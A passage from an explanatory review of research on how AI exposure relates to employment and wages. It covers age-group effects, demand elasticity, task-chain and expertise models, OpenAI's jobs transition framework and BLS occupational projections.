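A one-standard-deviation rise in the index is associated with about 0.5 percentage points less employment growth. This may not be displacement, because the index can rise without any additional AI hiring. Suppose a country hires 100 people with AI skills in each of two years, while a recession cuts its total hires from 1,000 to 900. The index rises by about 0.11 and employment growth slows, both because of the recession. The publisher doesn't release the counts of AI hires and total hires, so outsiders can't tell which one changed the index.

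The European link is also fragile. It disappears from the newest data if the researchers leave out 2021, when the employment survey changed. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect is 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as the one it found, mainly because two or three countries supply most of the information. The lack of a clear effect in these data therefore doesn't show that AI has had no effect on European jobs.

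### Have wages fallen instead?

Employers could respond to AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs. Apollo, an investor, studied 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025. In occupations that score at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure, it found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. It found the largest declines among service workers and low earners, and none among top earners.

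The comparison assumes that pay in high- and low-exposure occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI, which is doubtful for these years. In Broady and colleagues' data, average pay rose 13.4% in 2023 in the occupations with the lowest Copilot scores, compared with 4.5% in those with the highest. They suggest that inflation and shortages of manual workers may be the reason. Fast pay growth in manual jobs makes pay growth in exposed jobs look weak, even if AI has no effect on it.

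In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages and the effect was small compared with the gap in young people's employment. The data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, so they could miss cuts in those.

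### Is it the measure or the age group?

Much of the conflict between the US studies comes from the age groups they examine. The table uses the payroll data to show how employment in the most exposed fifth changed relative to the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |
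| 31–34 | −1.4 points | −1.5 points |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points | +1.3 points |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points | −2.9 points |

Only the two figures for the youngest group are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the second barely is. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, so a study of all workers could easily miss what is happening to them. If they were 8% of an occupation's workforce, an 18% shortfall among them would reduce its total employment by about 1.4%.

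The choice of exposure measure matters much less for this age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, including Felten and colleagues' scores and Microsoft's observed-use measure. With each one, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell 10–13% from its 2022 level, while employment in the least exposed fifths grew.

For workers of all ages, whether high-risk occupations appear to have lost jobs can depend on the risk measure used. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found a small rise in unemployment with two measures and none with three others. In Yin and colleagues' county study, the result also changed when a different AI model did the rating. When the average effect is close to zero, small differences in how measures rank occupations can change whether the estimate is positive or negative.

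The choice of exposure score may also explain the most pessimistic result. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) used the same survey as Eckhardt and Goldschlag but a score that reflects newer AI. According to Lund and colleagues, an additional 10 points of exposure in that study was associated with a decline in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points by early 2025. If that held across the whole scale, and two occupations differed by 50 points of exposure, employment in the more exposed one would have fallen by at least 28 percentage points relative to the other. The payroll data show no gap near that size for workers as a whole.

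Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the studies' different starting dates. The studies by Pew and by Broady and colleagues start before the pandemic and find growth in exposed occupations. Studies that start in 2022 find weaker growth or none, because they leave out the years when office work did relatively well.

None of the US studies that track unemployment has found a large rise among exposed workers overall. The payroll data, Massenkoff and McCrory's survey results and Tucker's government records all show weaker hiring of young people into exposed work, but they don't establish that AI is the main cause.

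### Comparing people who use AI with people who don't

Exposure scores show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers have adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) measured adoption more directly in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* by asking Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and found no significant effect on either in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

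This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations, because it can compare people in the same job who do and don't use chatbots. But the study could find no change among existing workers even if firms were hiring fewer beginners, because people who were never hired have no chatbot use or hours to record. The results also predate AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, because the two groups differ in other ways. A growing firm may be more willing to pay for new software, which would make AI seem to create jobs. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI next year, and a study would then count the drop in hiring among firms without AI.

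## Why can a highly exposed occupation keep growing?

When AI makes workers faster, employers need fewer of them for the same amount of work. But faster work tends to get cheaper, and customers may then buy more of it. An exposed occupation grows if the extra sales need more labour than AI saves. How far AI can replace people also depends on how a job's tasks fit together and which are hard to learn, and an exposure score leaves out all of this.

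### How much more will customers buy?

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. If the elasticity stays constant, the change in employment is:

employment after / employment before = a × p^(−ε)

Here a is the new labour per unit of output as a share of the old, p is the new price as a share of the old, and ε is the elasticity. If AI cuts both labour per unit and price by 20%, a and p are both 0.8.

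| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The occupation shrinks if the elasticity is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The calculation assumes that wages, working hours and quality stay the same and that nothing else changes demand. It also assumes that the price falls by the same proportion as the labour needed per unit, which is true only if labour is the only cost and employers pass on the whole saving.

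That last assumption matters a lot. If wages make up only half of the price, cutting labour per unit by 20% lowers the price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 17% and employment falls by 6%. The occupation would need an elasticity above about 2.1 to grow.

Higher sales are unlikely to protect many clerical jobs. Bookkeeping accounts for a tiny share of the price of a car, so doing it faster won't help a car maker sell many more cars. The bookkeepers' jobs depend mainly on whether the company wants more bookkeeping once it is cheaper.

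In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, the King's College London economist Bouke Klein Teeselink explains that assembly lines made car workers far more productive, yet their numbers rose because many more people could afford cars. Klein Teeselink expects something similar for services that are now luxuries, such as interior design. But economists know little about which occupations have elastic demand, so it is hard to predict which ones will grow.

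### Tasks that depend on each other

Exposure scores add up tasks as if each were separate. In many jobs, one bad step spoils the result. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Substack, gives the example of a cook who follows only most of a recipe. The essay explains a model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb in which a job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks:

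output = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(n)

Suppose the quality of a worker's task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks. A worker who spends one hour on each of four tasks achieves a quality of 1 on each, so output is 1. If software takes over one task at a quality of 0.9, the worker has 80 minutes for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output rises to 0.9 × 1.33³, or about 2.1.

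The tasks left after automation are bottlenecks because the job can't be finished without them. Workers become more valuable when they can concentrate on these tasks. The model probably exaggerates this benefit, since extra time doesn't always improve the work. Once a bookkeeper's accounts balance, another 20 minutes adds nothing. And if demand is inelastic, employers will still need fewer workers as each one becomes more productive.

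Demirer, Horton and colleagues also account for the order of tasks in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). They describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps in one go, with the data scientist checking only the draft. They call such a run of steps a chain. A long chain needs no more checking than a short one, but a mistake at any step means starting the chain again.

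AI can therefore save different amounts of time in two jobs with the same exposure. Suppose a job has ten tasks that each take five minutes by hand, or 50 minutes in total. Checking an AI attempt takes one minute. AI always succeeds at five of the tasks but gets the other five right only one time in ten, so a person should keep doing those.

| Order of tasks | Checking AI | Work by hand | Total |
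|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard tasks alternate | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| All the easy tasks come first | 1 minute | 25 minutes | 26 minutes |

Chains can also include tasks that a person does better. Suppose a task takes one minute by hand, AI succeeds at it 80% of the time, and each check of AI's output takes one minute. Getting a correct result from AI then takes 1.25 minutes of checking on average, so the worker should do the task if it stands alone. But if it falls between two tasks that AI always gets right, AI can do all three with only the final output checked, which still takes 1.25 minutes on average, compared with three minutes if the worker does the middle one. Rating the task in isolation would not account for this saving.

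To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings with Anthropic's records of Claude use in 872 occupations. The AI model GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a likely order. Sales engineers, history teachers and supervisors of firefighters each have 25 tasks, 32% of them exposed, but people use Claude for a larger share of the tasks in occupations where the exposed ones are closer together in that order.

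The pattern across all occupations is less certain. Scattered tasks go with lower AI use only when the researchers include tasks that need added software in their measure of scatter. They leave those tasks out when they adjust for exposure, so the measure may partly reflect how many such tasks an occupation has, as well as where they fall.

A second test compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to use Claude for a task if they also used it for the task just before or after. This is better evidence for chains, although it depends on an AI model's estimate of the task order. Neither test measured employment.

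### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Suppose half of the tasks in each of two bookkeeping jobs are exposed to AI. In the first job, AI enters the invoices and the bookkeeper handles the difficult tax questions. In the second, AI answers the tax questions and the bookkeeper chases missing receipts. The jobs have the same exposure score, but the first now requires more expertise and the second requires less.

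*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that this difference pushes pay and employment in opposite directions. If the remaining work is harder, fewer people can do it and pay rises. If it is easier, pay falls but more people can enter the occupation. An exposed occupation can therefore grow because it has become less skilled, which its existing workers may not welcome. Their *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who did similar routine work 40 years ago. Both occupations seemed bound to become obsolete, but they fared differently.

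Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey found signs of the pay effect in hundreds of millions of job adverts from 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the more expert parts, as in junior software engineering. The increase in pay was slight over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*.

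Despite the higher pay, job adverts for occupations with many exposed tasks fell by 6.1% on average, and by more in countries with strict employment protection. The researchers think employers there are reluctant to hire people they may later struggle to dismiss. Klein Teeselink told Singh that a similar slowdown in the UK might reflect uncertainty about AI rather than work AI had already taken over. If so, some of the lost hiring could return.

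### Jobs that keep their name but change their content

An exposure score describes a fixed list of tasks. Lund and colleagues point out that AI may change which tasks exist and how people organise them. They also note that task lists miss tacit knowledge and working relationships. A job can survive with the same title while much of its content changes.

Tong, Wu and Evans (2021), in *Low-Skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure*, measured such changes in 167 million US job adverts covering 727 occupations from 2010 to 2018. They used embeddings to measure how far apart the old and new skills were, because a new skill can be close to one a worker already has, as when a programmer learns another programming language. Earlier research had counted how many skills changed and found the most change in technical jobs.

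Measuring by distance reversed the result. By the earlier count, programmers' skills had changed nearly three times as much as those of food batchmakers, who run equipment that makes food in bulk. By distance, the batchmakers' skills had moved almost five times as far as the programmers', partly because employers had started to ask for database skills in batchmaker job adverts. The researchers estimate that a batchmaker would need 51 days of schooling to catch up, and a programmer 11.

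Those figures are rough. They come from pairs of adverts for the same occupation, one of which asked for extra skills. The distance between the skills had a correlation of only 0.15 with the extra education required.

In job adverts that predate ChatGPT, farming, construction and transport jobs changed the most, and management, finance and computing jobs the least. That is almost the reverse of recent exposure rankings. Jobs with low exposure scores can therefore still change, though adverts this old don't show how language models affect jobs.

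More recent data suggest that AI helps people take on work from other occupations. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* classified work messages from ChatGPT Business users who had stated their role. Most were generic, such as requests for help with an email, but 21.8% concerned tasks from the user's own occupation and 16.8% concerned tasks from another. A marketing manager who now analyses the sales data has a broader job, though an analyst may have lost some work. Demirer and colleagues show that AI can also make it worthwhile to merge two specialised jobs into one, so an occupation could disappear while people continue to do its work.

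Exposure is also a poor guide to whether the changed job will be more pleasant. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared exposure with 21 O\*NET ratings of working conditions in 754 US occupations. Jobs with higher exposure to language models had less repetitive, dirty or dangerous work and gave workers more say over their work. Most of this association disappeared after Yu adjusted for physical demands, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero once Yu also adjusted for education and pay. The association mainly reflects the difference between desk work and manual work.

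Yu counts 41 million jobs with low exposure and worse conditions than the median, including those of construction labourers and nursing assistants. AI that speeds up desk work may do little for these workers. Even where AI does reach a job, it may not improve the worst part, as when software plans a driver's route but doesn't make the road safer.

### OpenAI's framework

Some researchers have tried to combine several of these mechanisms in one classification. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorts 921 US occupations, with about 148 million jobs, for OpenAI. It asks three questions:

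- Can AI do a meaningful share of the work?
- Does the work still need a person, because of the law, personal relationships or physical tasks?
- If the work becomes cheaper, will demand grow enough to make up for the labour saved?

The answers produce four groups.

| Group | Can AI do much of it? | Does it need a person? | Will demand grow enough? | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | Yes | Not strongly | No, or unclear | 18% |
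| Will reorganise | Yes | Yes | No | 24% |
| Grow with AI | Yes | Either | Yes | 12% |
| Less immediate change | No clear pressure in one direction | | | 46% |

(One passage gives 25% for the second group.) The second question matters for occupations such as court reporting, which is among the most exposed on some measures, but in most places the law still requires a person to certify each transcript. Jobs in the second group may still decline, because each employer may need fewer people even if the work can't be done without a person.

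OpenAI sells the technology that the framework assesses, so it has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs. Its models also supplied two of the three inputs. GPT-5.4 judged which occupations need a person, and OpenAI's models estimated how much demand would rise over two to three years if prices fell by 10%. The third input, the exposure ratings, comes from Eloundou and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI.

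Richmond describes the elasticities as rough and says they are largely consistent with published research. For teachers, the model's estimates are between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers found 0.72. All of these are below 1, so the difference wouldn't change the direction of the prediction. But an error of that size could move an occupation with an elasticity near 1 from "grow with AI" to one of the shrinking groups.

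The framework's checks against data don't yet support its distinctions. ChatGPT use covers 23.8% of working time in the high-risk group and 22.7% in the group that should grow. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in both groups, and it rose most, by 0.6 points, among people from jobs with "less immediate change". Richmond stresses that the categories aren't forecasts of job losses, and OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* repeats this warning.

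### The Bureau's case studies

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics considers many of the same factors, but one occupation at a time. Its *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) explains the projections for 2023 to 2033, which show total employment growing by 4.0%.

| Occupation | Projected change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | Cheaper software raises demand, and AI systems need developers |
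| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% | The population is ageing, and older clients trust automated advice less |
| Lawyers | +5.2% | Demand continues, and lawyers must check AI's output |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | AI speeds up document review |
| Credit analysts | −3.9% | AI can turn financial data into credit scores |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4% | AI can estimate damage from photographs |

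Lawyers and paralegals both do highly exposed work in the same firms, but the Bureau expects lawyers to do better because clients want a person's advice and someone has to deal with AI's mistakes. Like Richmond, the Bureau expects strong demand for software. It covers fewer occupations than OpenAI does, but readers can see and dispute each of its arguments, which is harder to do with a single elasticity from a language model.

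The projections use information available in June 2024 and assume that technology will change employment about as fast as it has in the past. That assumption has worked well for projecting the number of truck drivers. In the 2010s, the Bureau did not adjust its projections for self-driving vehicles, and the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

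The Bureau has also been too cautious. When digital cameras were replacing film, it projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. Its explanation was good, but employment fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800.

### How a job with a low score can shrink

Photographic process workers also show how a job can disappear without a machine taking over its tasks. Customers stopped using film, so there was less of it to process. All of the workers' tasks could have been rated hard to automate, and the job would still have declined. AI could have similar indirect effects. If an insurance company closes an office because AI can do the work there, the café next door loses customers, even though AI can't serve food.

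Other technologies can also replace workers whom language models barely affect. aleximas argues that truck drivers and warehouse workers are at more risk than their scores suggest, because their jobs consist of a few core tasks. An employer that spent $10 million to automate a task would save the worker's whole wage if it were the only task left in the job, but would still need the worker if 19 others remained. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to automate jobs with few tasks. Self-driving trucks already operate on some routes, and Klein Teeselink told Singh that taxi drivers should be worried about the next ten years.

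Workers can also suffer in an occupation that isn't shrinking if displaced workers compete with them for jobs, as happened to electricians and childcare workers in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' mobility simulation.

### What if AI takes on whole jobs?

Most of these protections depend on AI doing only part of the work. Each could weaken as AI improves.

Demand can't rise without limit. If AI cut labour per unit and price by 95%, an elasticity of 1.5 would imply that employment more than quadruples, but sales would have to rise 89-fold. Demand for tax returns, for example, is unlikely to grow that much. Elasticity is likely to fall as customers get all they want. Richmond also warns that AI could make some work so cheap and abundant that demand can't keep up. Once AI needs no human help, extra sales create no jobs in that occupation, however elastic demand is.

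Bottlenecks could also ease suddenly. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take half an hour by hand, and checking an AI attempt at any run of steps takes an hour. If AI gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes all ten without a mistake in only 11% of attempts, so getting a good result would take about nine hours of checking on average. Shorter runs aren't worth automating either, so the worker does everything by hand in five hours. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes all ten without a mistake in 60% of attempts, and the work takes 1.7 hours on average.

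Between those two points, AI improves by 15 percentage points per step and the worker's time falls by two-thirds. Employment could therefore hold steady for years while AI gets better, and then drop quickly. Demirer and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in their model. A reader commenting on the aleximas essay similarly argues that bottlenecks may make workers more and more valuable until AI can do the last task.

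Past employment growth is therefore weak evidence that an exposed occupation is safe. But this doesn't mean a sudden drop is coming, because real jobs may have bottleneck tasks that stay hard to automate, and employers still have to reorganise the work.

Legal requirements and customers' preferences don't depend on AI's ability in the same way. A court can require a human signature even if AI never makes a mistake, and people may still pay to watch human dancers when robots dance better. But both laws and preferences can change. Many people would rather speak to a human customer service representative, yet Richmond doesn't count this preference as a need for a human, and the Bureau expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5.0% by 2033.
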